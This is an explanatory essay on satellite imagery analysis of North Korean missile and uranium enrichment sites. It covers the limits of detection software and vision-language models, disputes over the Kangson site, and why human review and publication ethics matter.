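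Searches have also become very fast. *Lens*, published in November 2026, describes a system that searched 1.31 million image patches in 0.44 seconds on a single processor thread. The system represents each patch as a list of numbers describing colour and other visual features, then compares patches by the angle between their lists. It is poorly suited to finding anything that moves, because it first merges the images from a period into one by taking the median value of each pixel. If a missile launcher stood in the open on two days out of 30, the merged image would show only empty ground.

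Accuracy has improved less than speed and convenience. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested models designed to detect any object the user names. None combined high precision with high recall. One family of models, Grounding DINO, produced few false positives but missed many objects, and in one image it drew a single box around two basketball courts. Another model, OWLv2, separated the courts but added many false positives. An analyst searching for missile sites would probably prefer false positives to missed sites, but would then need a second test to narrow the results.

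*Built Environment Reasoning from Remote Sensing Imagery Using Large Vision--Language Models* (2026) found that general models also had trouble with satellite images, particularly when estimating quantities. Further training on a limited amount of data improved them substantially. This is encouraging for nonproliferation, where analysts will never have many examples, although a "limited" amount can still mean far more than 20 examples.

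Comparing two images may be harder. *SenseBench* (2026) tested 29 vision-language models on 10,815 examples of image defects and found that they were poor at relating one image to another and wrote fluent descriptions that hid mistakes about what was in the image. The test covered image quality, not construction between two dates, so it is only indirect evidence about change detection. Still, an analyst who asks one of these models what changed at Dawadmi has good reason to check the answer.

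Stronger models have appeared since those tests in the first half of 2026, and they may do better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Those tasks were not missile searches, and a model can be useful for sorting images before it can do an analyst's whole job.

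Now that an analyst can describe a missile factory to a model in a sentence, the shortage of labels affects testing more than searching. Labels can be hard to get even for ordinary targets. The *Lens* team could not get outlines of individual irrigated fields to score its system against, so it used general land-cover maps instead. Anyone testing a new model on North Korea would have little more than the few known sites that CNS had.

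## Why must a person check what the software finds?

Software can detect that a piece of ground has changed, but an analyst still has to identify the new object and decide whether to publish the finding, pass it to a government or wait. This would be true even if the software found every missile site. Two images may be enough to establish a change, but identifying its cause often takes information that satellites don't collect, and the right response depends on whom a mistake would harm.

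### A train leaves Sanumdong

A picture from 22 February 2019 showed trucks, rail cars and two cranes at Sanumdong, a rocket plant near Pyongyang. Jeffrey Lewis thought it looked as if workers were building a rocket, but Hanham could not identify the train's cargo. In Planet's images two weeks later, the train and one crane had gone, and there was less traffic. According to the NPR story that Open Nuclear Network excerpted, workers might have paused to wait for parts, or a rocket might already have left.

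The train's origin did not help Hanham, because North Korea has assembled both intercontinental missiles and satellite-launch rockets at Sanumdong. In Open Nuclear Network's *Satellite images reveal activity at North Korean rocket facility* (2019), she added that she did not know how far the train had travelled. Following it might not have helped either, because the rail yard at Sohae, the likely launch site, has a roof that blocks the view from above. Better software using the same pictures would have faced the same problem.

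Lewis thought a satellite launch was the more likely explanation, but he based this on information from outside the images. North Korean officials had spoken of plans to launch two satellites, and Kim Jong Un had reportedly visited the plant in late 2017 to prepare. The distinction mattered to Lewis because rockets designed to launch satellites usually make poor missiles. But a State Department official said that even a space launch would break North Korea's commitments, so identifying the cargo would not have settled how the United States should respond. Hanham said she hoped the United States would not overreact.

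### Dark objects at Sunan

Hanham's 2022 ethics workbook, *Setting Your Moral Compass*, includes a case in which the response could have been far more dangerous. Two fictional students, Olivia and Jungho, monitor North Korea for their professor in August 2017. The country has just tested two intercontinental missiles, and the American president has threatened "fire and fury". Jungho notices new dark objects on a pale airstrip at Sunan, Pyongyang's international airport. They could be part of preparations for a launch, or containers left there before construction work.

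Jungho tries to measure the objects. Each pixel covers 70 centimetres, and Hanham gives a possible error of 1.4 metres, or two pixels, so an object that measures 20 metres could be 18.6 to 21.4 metres long. That would rule out a single 40-foot shipping container, which is 12.2 metres long. But a 40-foot container and a 20-foot one, parked end to end with a half-metre gap, would be about 18.8 metres long, which is within that range, and the gap would be narrower than a pixel.

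The width is even less certain. If the object measures 3 metres across, its true width could be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.4 metres. Jungho averages several measurements to reduce mistakes in judging where the edges are, but averaging does not remove an error that affects every measurement, such as mistaking a shadow for part of the object. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a box 3 metres high casts a 3-metre shadow, which is more than twice the error Hanham gives.

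Working analysts have the same trouble with sharper pictures. Jenny Town, then managing editor of 38 North, a website that analyses North Korea, showed the American radio programme The World an image of what might have been a missile launcher or four trucks parked close together. Her pictures had a resolution of about 46 centimetres, and she had at least two or three analysts look at each one.

Olivia and Jungho search for a sharper image from the same day but find none. If they wait for another, the missile may launch before it arrives. If they publish, they might encourage a pre-emptive strike in response to what are only containers, or to a real launch that is only a test. Hanham points out that they could also give the information to a few people, or work with a journalist who knows the subject.

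She based the story on a real event. On 29 August 2017, North Korea launched a Hwasong-12 missile from Sunan airport. The missile flew over Hokkaido, Japan, and landed in the Pacific about 2,700 kilometres away. The students in the story feared an intercontinental missile, but the Hwasong-12 has only an intermediate range, so even a correct warning of a launch could have exaggerated the threat. The real analyst who faced the dilemma chose not to publish. Someone else soon did, and the analyst later said they would make the same decision again. Staying silent may have achieved little, but the analyst could not have known that.

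It can be hard to decide what to do even when the image is clear. Open Nuclear Network's *The Gray Spectrum*, which grew out of a 2019 workshop on ethics, describes an analyst who obtained an image of the Fukushima nuclear plant 48 hours after the 2011 tsunami. She could see that the damage was much worse than the size of the evacuation zone implied. Publishing might have helped residents protect themselves, or it might have caused panic and hindered rescuers. She had four hours to decide, and sent the information privately to contacts in governments and other organisations.

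Hanham has also chosen not to publish some of her own measurements. *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence* (Hanham and Shin, 2020) describes how she used a photograph of a purported North Korean nuclear warhead to estimate its size and study its surface. She learned so much that she worried that publishing the measurements would help someone design a weapon. A more accurate measuring program would have increased that risk.

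### What context added at Kangson

Geo4Nonpro's best-known discovery, Kangson, depended heavily on what analysts knew about North Korea. Enrichment plants use thousands of spinning machines, called centrifuges, to concentrate the form of uranium that bombs need. From above, a building full of centrifuges looks much like any other large hall, so the CNS team that found Kangson studied the building's surroundings.

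The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) describes a wall about a kilometre long, blocks of flats in a district of simple houses, and what appeared to be two monuments. Eight winter images showed no snow on the main hall's roof, although neighbouring roofs had some, which suggested a heat source inside. In Oscar's *Remote Sensing Sleuths Suss Out WMDs*, the CNS researcher Grace Liu said the team also looked for sites with few entrances and a checkpoint. The team knew that good flats might house skilled workers, and that North Korea builds monuments where its leaders have visited.

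Press reports in mid-2018 narrowed the team's search by revealing that American intelligence called the site Kangson, an old name for the town of Chollima. Lewis searched that area and ruled out other buildings, and an American official then confirmed the location to The Diplomat.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the tip-off could have helped. Suppose the area has 20 large, guarded sites, one of which is an enrichment plant. Every enrichment plant has a monument, and so do half of the other sites. Finding a monument at a site raises the chance that it is the plant from 5% to about 10%. Five unrelated clues of that strength would raise it to 63%. If the team had been choosing among 1,000 such sites across the country, the same five clues would have raised it to only 3%.

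Real clues are also related to one another, because a government that values a site may give it a wall, a monument and good housing whether the site makes centrifuges or tractors. Five such clues may be little better as evidence of centrifuges than one.

In 2018, Lewis said that his team could not tell whether Kangson was an enrichment plant. Hanham was less cautious when Oscar interviewed her for a software company's blog, saying that the plant was "making the fissile material for North Korean nuclear weapons".

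### The dispute over Kangson

Other specialists soon disagreed. 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) argued that the location suggested some other use. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), raised the most detailed objections in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020). He noted that many important North Korean institutions have walls and monuments. The main building's windows suggested that it had an upper floor, which would be unusual for an enrichment plant because centrifuges normally stand on heavy concrete pads. He also could not find air-conditioning units like those visible at the known enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

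Heinonen also calculated that a plant of this size would need 40 to 60 deliveries or removals of uranium hexafluoride cylinders a year. Governments monitoring the site had not noticed any. He concluded that Kangson probably made parts for centrifuges, and that only an inspection could establish its purpose.

The best new evidence came from photographs taken on the ground, which North Korean state media published in September 2024. They showed Kim among centrifuges at an unnamed plant. A few weeks earlier, the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) had noted only that Kangson shared some features with the Yongbyon plant. Analysts could now compare the columns and beams in the photographs with satellite images of Kangson under construction.

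Lewis and Heinonen still disagreed, according to Radio Free Asia's *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site* (2024). Lewis thought the photographs were a good match for Kangson, while Heinonen thought that partitions in a new annex made it unsuitable for centrifuges and suggested that Kim had visited a third, unknown plant. That November, in the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi said the photographs were consistent with Kangson's main building and annex, and called the site an undeclared enrichment facility.

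A newer building at Yongbyon has strengthened the case. In *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?*, Lewis and Lair (2025) thought a hall under construction there might be an enrichment plant, partly because it resembled Kangson. Kim visited a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon in June 2026, apparently the same building. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) also notes the resemblance and counts Kangson among the country's existing enrichment plants.

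The IAEA concluded from photographs of the visit that the Yongbyon building had centrifuges on both floors, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). This weakens Heinonen's objection to an upper floor at Kangson, although the two buildings were built more than 20 years apart. The agency also reported signs that Kangson's annex had begun operating in January 2026.

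The original identification was therefore probably right, but no inspector has confirmed it. The agency has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, as The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reported in November. It described a further extension at Yongbyon as "externally complete", which is about as much as a satellite image can show.

Heinonen knew a great deal about enrichment and gave specific reasons for his view, yet he was probably wrong. A reviewer's objections can be useful, but if CNS had needed Heinonen's approval to publish, it might have dropped a correct finding.

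### Checks before publication

Hanham and her colleagues wanted analysts to test their findings before making them public. Hanham and Shin planned internal peer review at Open Nuclear Network, followed by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to prove a conclusion wrong. Trusted outsiders would take part, and the organisation would have a procedure for handling disagreements within the team. Participants at the 2019 workshop also suggested a review network covering several organisations and an ombudsman to investigate complaints of bad analysis.

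In her workbook, Hanham advises analysts to disclose the limits of their research, including the image's resolution. She also asks them to practise writing the headline and first paragraph, because most readers will go no further. If the headline reports a missile, those readers would miss a warning about containers in the tenth paragraph.

Open Nuclear Network promised to make following a code of conduct a condition of employment. Hanham and Shin did not want staff to treat the code as a checklist, since it could not anticipate every dilemma. *The Gray Spectrum* acknowledged that there was little evidence that codes improve ethical practice and recommended combining them with training, discussion and enforcement.

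These proposals concern people, so applying them to machine learning is an inference, but most would transfer easily. A reviewer could examine a flagged place before seeing the software's confidence score, so that the score does not influence the first reading. A red team could look for the most likely innocent explanation, such as a quarry. When analysts publish a finding, they could report the software's recall and precision on similar terrain, and whether a tip-off had told them where to search.

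A second AI model could do some of this checking. Current models can read press reports and compare photographs with satellite images, and they may eventually identify buildings better than most analysts. The case for human review would then depend more on accountability. *The Gray Spectrum* argues that analysts should have to explain what they did, and why, to outsiders who are free to criticise them. A model can produce an explanation, but an organisation cannot hold it responsible for a false alarm as it can an employee.

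### The case against relying on review

Analysts may have too much to review. A search of a whole country can produce thousands of false alarms, and having three analysts check each one would triple the work. People also miss things, as CNS did for years at Dawadmi. These are good reasons to let software sort the images, but weaker reasons to publish its findings without a check, because analysts publish far fewer findings than a detector flags.

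Reviewers also cannot correct a mistake they never see. In the 2017 search of south-eastern China, software discarded a real missile site before anyone looked at it. Checking a random sample of discarded image tiles would rarely catch such an error. If software had discarded 990,000 tiles, three of which contained missile sites, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 0.3% chance of including one. A more useful check would be to add pictures of known sites to the images the software searches, then count how many reach the reviewer and how many the reviewer recognises. However, North Korea has few known sites to use for this.

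Reviewers can trust software too much, which psychologists call automation bias. An analyst who has seen a detector be right ten times in a row may check the eleventh find less carefully. After hundreds of false alarms, the same analyst may start dismissing real sites. Pictures of known quarries and farms would help reveal too much trust in the software, and the hidden pictures of known sites would help reveal too little.

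Deadlines make careful review harder. Hanham and Shin found that analysts felt pressure to be accurate, fast and newsworthy, and that these aims could conflict. In the Sunan story, Jungho expects other groups to report the objects within hours. He could publish the change first and identify the objects later, but in August 2017 even a report of unexplained objects on a North Korean airstrip might have caused alarm.

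Human reviewers can also fall for deliberate deception. Joel Wit, who founded 38 North, told The World that North Korean officials know when satellites pass overhead and can time activity to send a signal or confuse observers. People can deceive imagery models too, and *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) addresses that threat. Evidence from the ground can also mislead. The photographs that did most to resolve the argument over Kangson came from North Korean state media, so analysts relied on pictures the government had chosen to release.
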